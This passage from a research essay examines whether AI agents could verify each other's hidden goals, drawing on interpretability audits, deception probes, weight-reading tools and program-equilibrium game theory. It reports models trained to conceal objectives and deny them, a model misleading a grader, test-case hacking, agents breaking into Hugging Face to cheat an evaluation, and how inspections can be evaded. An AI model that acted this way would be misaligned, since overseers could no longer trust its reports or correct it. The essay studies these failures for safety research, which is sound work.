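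Agarwal also argues that a fast method can examine only finitely many inputs, and that a misaligned system could behave well on all of them. The example is a system with one weight, θ, that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without trying an input between those two values, but an inspector with the weights could read θ directly. The argument is sound for someone who can only query a system, but the paper applies it to all verification. The proof about f(x) above shows that an inspector can cover infinitely many inputs without running any.

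Agarwal accepts that today's language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have limited input and finite precision. An inspector could therefore, in principle, check every input. This is impractical, because a model with 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them has 10^5,000,000 inputs of full length. Still, the limits make the problem very large rather than impossible, and large problems sometimes have structure that a clever method can exploit.

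*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also accepts that exhaustive search could verify a fixed, finite system. Its main objection is that a general AI will modify itself, and that no algorithm can predict for every such system whether it will still be safe after the next change. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But two agents with an agreement don't need to predict every possible change, because they can agree that neither will install new weights until the other has checked them. Each check is then again about one particular network. This may be slow, and some updates may fail the check, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

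Designers can also make systems easier to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose instead building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every run to end. A simple case is to pass the bidding network's output through one more line of code, min(bid, budget), so that the agent provably never bids above its budget, whatever its weights are.

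This works because the budget rule concerns a single number. Nobody has shown how to build a system as capable as a large language model entirely from operations with useful guarantees. Ensuring that a program stops doesn't make it easy to verify either, since each run of the bidding network already stops after two lines of arithmetic. Melo and colleagues undermine the claim that no AI can be verified, but the systems they can construct may not include an existing trained model.

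### What a superhuman prover would change

A much better mathematician would find some of these difficulties smaller. It might notice that thousands of units in a network never affect the property in question, or that billions of patterns are variations on a few cases. It could also help design networks to have such regularities.

The inspector wouldn't have to trust this mathematician, because a simple program can check a formal proof line by line, even if the proof took great skill to find. Any mistake or trick in the proof would make the check fail. An agent could therefore accept a proof that a far more capable counterpart gave about its own weights. Few other forms of evidence have this advantage, since a capable and dishonest agent could make its explanations or its record of good conduct misleading.

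A superhuman prover is still an algorithm, so the general hardness results apply to it too. If a network lacks the property, no proof exists, although the prover may find an input that shows the violation. If the network has the property, the proof may still be too long to use. Most complexity theorists believe that for problems like this one, some true statements have no short proof in any system of rules, in which case greater intelligence would not help the prover find one. Pérez-Acle gives a similar limit for programs in general: any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down fails to cover some safe program of about n bits.

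The counterpart may also become harder to analyse as provers improve, because the same progress will probably produce larger models that keep longer notes and use more tools.

### The missing specification

Any prover also needs a specification. The budget rule is easy to specify because it compares two numbers that the network receives or produces. Bollig contrasts such properties with the correctness of a program that recognises animals in photographs. To prove that it recognises dogs, someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and with such a definition "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Good intentions are even harder to define. People can reliably label pictures of dogs, but they have no comparable set of examples in which they know what a model intended.

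Ward and colleagues define intention exactly, so an inspector could try to prove that the counterpart never acts in order to make its partner lose. But to apply the definition, the inspector needs a formal model of the world, with a variable for the partner's losses and rules for how each action affects them. Any proof would be about that model of the world. A language model produces words, and whether an email it writes harms the recipient depends on facts that the weights don't contain.

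Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an AI that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds. This help seems harmless, but it becomes dangerous when a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. No examination of the AI could have revealed this in advance. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme tries to deal with such cases by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann points out that its guarantees are only as good as the world model and the specification. He also doubts that anyone can write a specification of human values, because people disagree about them and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI.

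Two agents negotiating a truce have an easier task, because they can specify its terms without defining human values. They can express many terms as numbers, such as a minimum price or a limit on transfers, and might then prove that their networks will respect them. They can't do the same for a promise to act in good faith where the terms don't cover a situation, because they would have to specify what good faith requires in situations they haven't foreseen.

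## What researchers have found by reading weights and activations

An inspector who can't write down what good faith requires can still search the counterpart's weights and activations for signs of bad faith. Methods for doing this are hard to evaluate, because when a search finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find or the search may have missed something. Researchers therefore test the methods on models in which they have planted a hidden objective, meaning a goal or habit that the model does not disclose when asked. Because they know the objective, they can check whether an investigator has found it.

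### The auditing game

Much of this work builds on a language model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever a reward model would score highly. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and they have biases that a language model can learn to exploit.

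Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe how it was trained. Training began with invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, listing 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to visit a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

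Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model without telling them what it was hiding, and three found out. An inspector with only the weights might do worse, because access to the training data was crucial to success. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the investigation many times. Some of the agents had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. These agents could succeed if the tool's training text included the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed if it didn't. The tool may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which even a complete inspection of code and hardware wouldn't include.

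### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing methods on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects.

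The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations in which it displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing tests in which it had displayed the behaviour. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to admit it. Some copies learned only from examples of evasive answers, while others were also penalised for admissions. Using every combination of planting and concealment method for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

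The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The best of these raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many fragments of text, which the target continued outside the chat format in which it had learned to be evasive. The success rate was 53.2% when the target wrote the *user's* next message, and 51.6% when the target was given the opening words of its own reply.

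White-box tools, which use the weights and activations, helped much less. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five. They included sparse autoencoders, adjustments to the activations meant to make the model more honest, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide it:

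| Source of the behaviour | Concealment training | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Evasive examples | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Evasive examples and penalties | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Evasive examples and penalties | 3.8 points lower |

The penalties applied only to what the models said in conversation, and nobody had trained these models to disguise their activations. An owner who wanted to defeat an inspection could also try training a model to do that.

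In one case, which resembles a danger that parties to an agreement might face, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one copy of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles were applied to the models' activations on 50 general questions. If none of those questions came from a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, the activations may have contained little trace of the favouritism. Activations depend on the input, as answers do, so an inspector with white-box tools still has to guess which situations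 matter.

The success rates overstate how well the investigator would do in a real inspection, because it was allowed ten guesses and started from the premise that the model was hiding something. An inspector of a real counterpart wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report that a model is hiding something.

### Why good evidence can go to waste

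Some tools revealed useful information that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often used a tool badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried text completion. When it could choose the opening words of a reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

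Misleading results also drew the investigator away from better lines of inquiry. The adjustment for honesty often made models report faults they didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with no tool. Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor had a similar effect. With them, the investigator questioned the model directly only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it would almost never have thought of otherwise.

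Finally, the investigator had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a component for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a strong hint. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating.

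A more capable investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and they say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. But the third difficulty comes partly from the problem itself, because thinking of a hypothesis is much harder than checking whether a clue fits it, and the number of possible hidden goals is enormous.

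Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further, on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in the differences between its activations before and after. An AI agent that compared these activations identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models, which they made by fine-tuning, may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

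Comparing weights from before and after an update is still worthwhile for an inspector. If a counterpart's owner provides both last month's weights and this month's, the inspector can look for what the update changed, but the comparison reveals little about a goal already present in the older version.

### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of tests with a natural language autoencoder, which produces sentences rather than a sparse autoencoder's lists of components, which someone has to interpret. It consists of two modified copies of the model under inspection. The *verbaliser* receives one activation, here meaning the long list of numbers at one point in the text and one depth in the network, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and uses them to estimate the original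 numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which pushes the verbaliser to include the information the reconstructor needs.

The researchers measure how much of the activation survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the share recovered is 0.7. The study's autoencoders recovered between 0.6 and 0.8.

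This objective does not require readable English, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

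The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation changed the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house". When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation from the case where a line of code rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers, the model much more often gave the odd numbers the user had asked for. The explanations therefore describe something that affects what the model does.

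The explanations also contain false statements, including made-up quotations and sources that don't appear in the text, though the invented details usually fit the subject. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recur at several points in the text. Researchers based these rules of thumb on statements about the *input*, which they could check more directly than statements about what the model was thinking.

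Two examples show how the tool's explanations bear on intentions. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing to that effect. In the second example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged that tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and noticed the conflict while answering, and had not planned to deceive. A different method, which traces how components of the activations affect the output, also showed that the model relied mainly on its earlier calculation.

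Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried their method on the reward-model game. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the reason for the target's odd behaviour, and it won only if it established that the target *knew* it was exploiting the biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the method, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

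This is probably the clearest case of an investigator recovering a planted motive from a model's internals. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it contained chocolate, and found an explanation that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. But the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, but it helped them connect those behaviours to a common cause.

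The researchers also knew in advance where to look. They read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located signals about reward-model bias. Explanations from two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar agent would not know which depth to read, and trying every depth would take a lot of computing. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main part of the training for a single depth took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so reading every activation in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

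A model may be unable to put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### Testing a denial

Probes take much less compute to train than autoencoders. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model states something it believes is false, so they did not have to decide whether it *intends* to deceive. Half of their 163,016 training conversations contain such a falsehood. In most cases, the falsehood contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label it without knowing anything else about the model.

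They first used the probes to catch sabotage. An AI agent carried out an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to complete a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for each.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such detectors as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probe scored 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, while the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference can be larger in practice. With one agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after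 sabotage began than a language model monitoring the same agent did. However, the agents were following explicit instructions in their input, so the probes were detecting the effect of those instructions, not a goal in the weights.

A second experiment is closer to the inspector's problem. It used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had a particular goal, which was sometimes its real one. A true denial and a false one can use identical words, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the model. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. It was only 0.63 for the last, which was supposed to underperform at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this model may not have believed that it had the goal, because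 the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

These results are impressive, with some qualifications. The researchers kept only the false denials that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged as lies, and only the honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably removed some hard cases. A simpler measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that it answered truthfully, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The question also has to name the goal, so a probe can help an inspector test the suspicion that a counterpart secretly favours a rival firm, but the inspector must already have that suspicion.

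Even the right question may not expose a hidden goal if it is asked in the wrong setting. One of the eight models recommended a fictional company called Bird Labs to paying business customers who wanted to rent graphics processors, but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe recognised 94% of its false denials to business customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When the model denied the same goal to free customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different character in each setting, although its weights are the same, and that the character for free customers may "believe" it has no such goal. Similarly, a counterpart whose treacherous character appears only with weak partners could give an honest-looking denial to a strong partner who questions it.

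### Reading weights without running the model

All these methods depend on someone choosing inputs for the model. Reading a hidden goal directly from the weights would remove that dependence. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) attempted this in *Weight Oracles* with very small networks of about 2,000 weights. They trained a language model to take the weights as input and answer questions about them.

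Researchers first asked a language model to work out what a small network would output. When it had to calculate a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The model had found a shortcut, which was to ignore the block's weights and rely on the block's input, and this method gave almost exactly the same score. After the researchers split the calculation into steps and used ordinary code to combine the results, the model reached 99% accuracy on networks it had not seen before.

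They then trained a version of the language model to recognise abnormal weights. The training data included about 4,400 networks with harmless faults, such as units that never switch on, but none with a planted trigger. They tested it on 100 new networks, half of which contained a trigger that made the network give an output of the attacker's choice. The AUROC was 0.93 on the standard kind of trigger and 0.81 on a mixture that included weaker triggers and ones designed to evade detection. The best simple statistical test did slightly better than the language model on the standard trigger in that mixture, but worse than guessing on the weaker ones. The language model scored at least 0.74 on every type.

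False alarms would be a problem in practice. At the setting that caught 94% of standard triggers, the language model also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 out of 1,000 networks contained a trigger, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would contain a trigger. Kabra and colleagues also say that the language model detects statistical traces of triggers, not the mechanism behind them, so it would not catch the provably undetectable kind. The method is also hard to scale, because feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million, and large language models have many billions.

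General-purpose models can already do some of this without special training. According to Ahmed (2026), Takehi and colleagues found in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game the network played. It also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. In the test most relevant to an inspector, GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could when it was able to examine how each model distributed its attention over a text.

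Ahmed wanted to know how much of this ability comes from reading the weights and how much from informed guessing. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no way to run them. Some of the classifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures in ten categories. Claude identified the collection and noticed that the weights separated four of the outputs (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals).

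Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the categories according to the usual order, so every name was wrong. It also mistook a network that sorted satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and it labelled one output "frog" although the output's strongest feature responded mostly to trees. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was again CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. Most of these were single runs with one model, and they don't refute Takehi and colleagues' results, but they show how a reader can find a correct pattern in the weights and take its meaning from somewhere else. An inspector who expects a trading agent to want profit could make the same mistake about the agent's goal.

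### Two laboratories change course

The most ambitious aim in this field is to reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into understandable parts and explaining how they produce everything it does. An inspector who could do this would have the best possible basis for judging what a counterpart wants, but two of the leading teams have moved away from this aim.

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could test on current models. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested had influenced his thinking.

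A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

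Neither change proves that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and a team may put off a long project because it has more pressing work. Still, the people who know the methods best aren't relying on having a complete explanation soon.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, or units, in models with up to trillions of weights. Researchers usually think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron for lack of space, but he thinks they misread such cases. A well-known example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On his account, it responds to a V shape that both share. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of that classifier made sense,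 but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some of the criticism of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If he is right, an inspector would start with neurons that are much easier to understand, but would still have to work out the model's goals from them. That step may be difficult even if every part is legible, because a pattern might exist only in what the parts do together, as with the chess program that often plays discovered attacks without having a component for them.

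### Would a much stronger reader be enough?

Progress has been quick, so present failures are a poor guide to what will be possible later. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals. Within months, Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of the same models, using more varied training data and more complex probes. In their sabotage tests, the probes were still improving at the largest amount of data they tried.

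AI systems may also speed up the research. Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on ten known failures, and the automated researchers outperformed 28 experienced people who each had up to eight hours. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from made no difference. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train a model on a huge number of experiments with another model, so that it can answer questions about that other model. One example is whether the model being studied has "an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly".

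Unlike AuditBench's investigator, a reader with superhuman skill could consider millions of hypotheses, recognise a faint clue, and know which situation to test next. It might also notice that two goals fit the evidence equally well, and work out what further evidence would distinguish them.

It is hard to check whether a method that reads weights and activations has correctly identified a model's hidden goals. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so they could use a benchmark to test whether each method worked. They contrast these with tasks such as finding out what a model secretly knows, where flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's mistakes pass unnoticed. The only such benchmarks for hidden goals use goals that researchers planted, and a method that performs well on them may have learned to recognise signs of planting.

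Researchers do have natural examples of bad conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. It also reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies cheating. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on falsehoods that models developed in China tell about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In such cases, people can confirm what the model did, or that what it said was false, but they can't confirm its reasons in the same way. Nobody has a collection of ordinary models with independently confirmed hidden goals, or a matching collection of models known to have none.

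METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this lack of evidence in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic has the models' weights, activations and training records, which is more than another agent would get from a complete inspection.

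Inspectors could come to trust a reader without confirmed examples by testing its predictions. If it reports that a counterpart wants to keep a truce only while its partner is strong, an inspector can show a copy of the counterpart a weak partner and see whether it breaks the truce. The inspector can also change the activations that supposedly represent the partner's strength, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the reward, and check whether the decision changes. A reader that passed thousands of such tests on many different models would deserve considerable confidence, even if no one understood how it worked. Steinhardt's plan similarly requires the model to turn each question into something experiments can test.

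These checks work best when the reader finds something. If the reader reports that a counterpart has no hidden goal, there is no particular situation to test and no activation to change. The main reason to believe the report is then the reader's past successes, which involved goals that somebody was able to bring out in an experiment. Those successes would not include a goal that affects behaviour only when the counterpart has a real chance at a decisive advantage.

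## How much verified transparency adds to trust between two agents

Any real inspection of a trained model will sometimes clear an agent that later cheats. Whether the inspection is still worthwhile depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, which game theorists can calculate. Their work starts with programs so simple that each player can learn everything it needs by reading them.

### Programs that read each other

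In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In his AXRP interview with Filan, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, describes a version in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. But whatever the other does, a player ends up $1 richer by taking, so two selfish players both take. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

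Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had the players submit programs that choose for them, and let each program read the other's text. One program a player might submit is:

```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own, both programs cooperate and each player gets $3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which is called a program equilibrium.

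Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to punish them. The outcome needn't be fair. For example, one player could always give while the other gives only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of $1.80 and $3.40. The more generous player accepts this because switching to any other program would earn them only $1.

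This program's weakness is that it requires an exact match. Both players defect if one copy has an extra space, or if it is reworded with the same meaning, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate".

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its basic program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Spacing and wording no longer matter, and an opponent that defects can never exploit the program, because a sound system cannot prove a false statement. But when two such programs play each other, the reasoning seems circular, because each has to prove what the other will do before it can choose.

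Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, worked out what happens when the programs can search only for proofs of up to k characters. They compared two designs:

- DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.
- CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

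When k is large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt and never takes advantage of one that cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two DUPOCs would do, and about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

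The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let C be the statement "both DUPOCs cooperate". If a short enough proof of C existed, each DUPOC would find it and cooperate, which would make C true. Löb's theorem holds that whenever a system of rules can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. So a proof of C exists, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length ensures that the programs find it. The same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate" shows that two CUPODs both defect. Because the theorem supports either outcome, the designer has to choose the program that leads to cooperation.

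CUPOD's behavior also depends on its limit on proof length. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because any proof of the defection is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

The CUPOD result suggests that two agents who cooperate only because neither can predict the other's defection may start to defect once they become transparent to each other. DUPOC has a different drawback. It cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will, so, as Critch and colleagues point out, it defects against an opponent made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse efficiently, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Large neural networks are probably the hardest opponents of this kind to analyse.

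### The endless loop and its fix

An agent that can't prove anything about its opponent's program can still run it and copy whatever it does. But if both agents do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes the loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet and ε is 5%, each program in the chain has a 95% chance of simulating the next, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates and each program before it copies that choice, so the two always cooperate. Against one of these programs, a program that always defects averages $1.15 in the dollar game, compared with $3 for cooperating.

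Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move. The program also cooperates with the basic proof-searching program, so players can cooperate even if they chose different methods.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If ε is 5%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number grows exponentially. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help, because a program that sees its opponent defect can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide how many rounds of simulation to run, and passes a shortened list to the programs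 it simulates, so the process must end. They prove that programs with a shared list can support nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and that simulation without a shared list can't support all of them.

The short programs also can't tell a simulated run from a real one, because the two are designed to look the same. Trained models, however, can often recognise a test.

### When the program is a network

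Each of these methods works less well when the program is a trained network. Comparing texts still works for exact copies of one model, which are common. But networks that behave identically can have different weights. If someone shuffled the 1,000 units of the small bidding network, moving each unit's weights along with it, the network would make the same bids, but a comparison of the two files would report a mismatch. Proofs are harder to find. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about the output of a large neural network, which is partly why they prefer simulation. Simulation still works, within the limits on testing a copy.

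Networks also lack a rule for responding to what they read, unless training happens to produce one or a programmer adds it. The programs above have such a rule, in the form of a line that connects the opponent's code to their own choice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "representational bottleneck" for networks, in which feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and the weights are too unstructured for the receiving network to interpret. The paper avoids this problem by having language models write each agent's strategy as ordinary code, which the other agent's language model can read and respond to.

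Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents of this kind in more detail. They first tested whether language models understand strategic code. The models read programs from a set of 239 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

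Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. After each of ten rounds, a model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

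Within a round, an opponent did not need to know whether the model that wrote a program was deceptive, because the program did the playing. But the instruction to deceive was in the model's prompt and still governed what it would write for the next round. Readable programs therefore make a single round transparent, but a relationship over many rounds also depends on the model that writes them. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied mainly on how the opponent had played.

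Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, put transparency directly into the numbers that an agent learns. Each player i has one adjustable number θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. When γ is zero, neither responds at all. Both players then learn selfishly, by repeatedly moving their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

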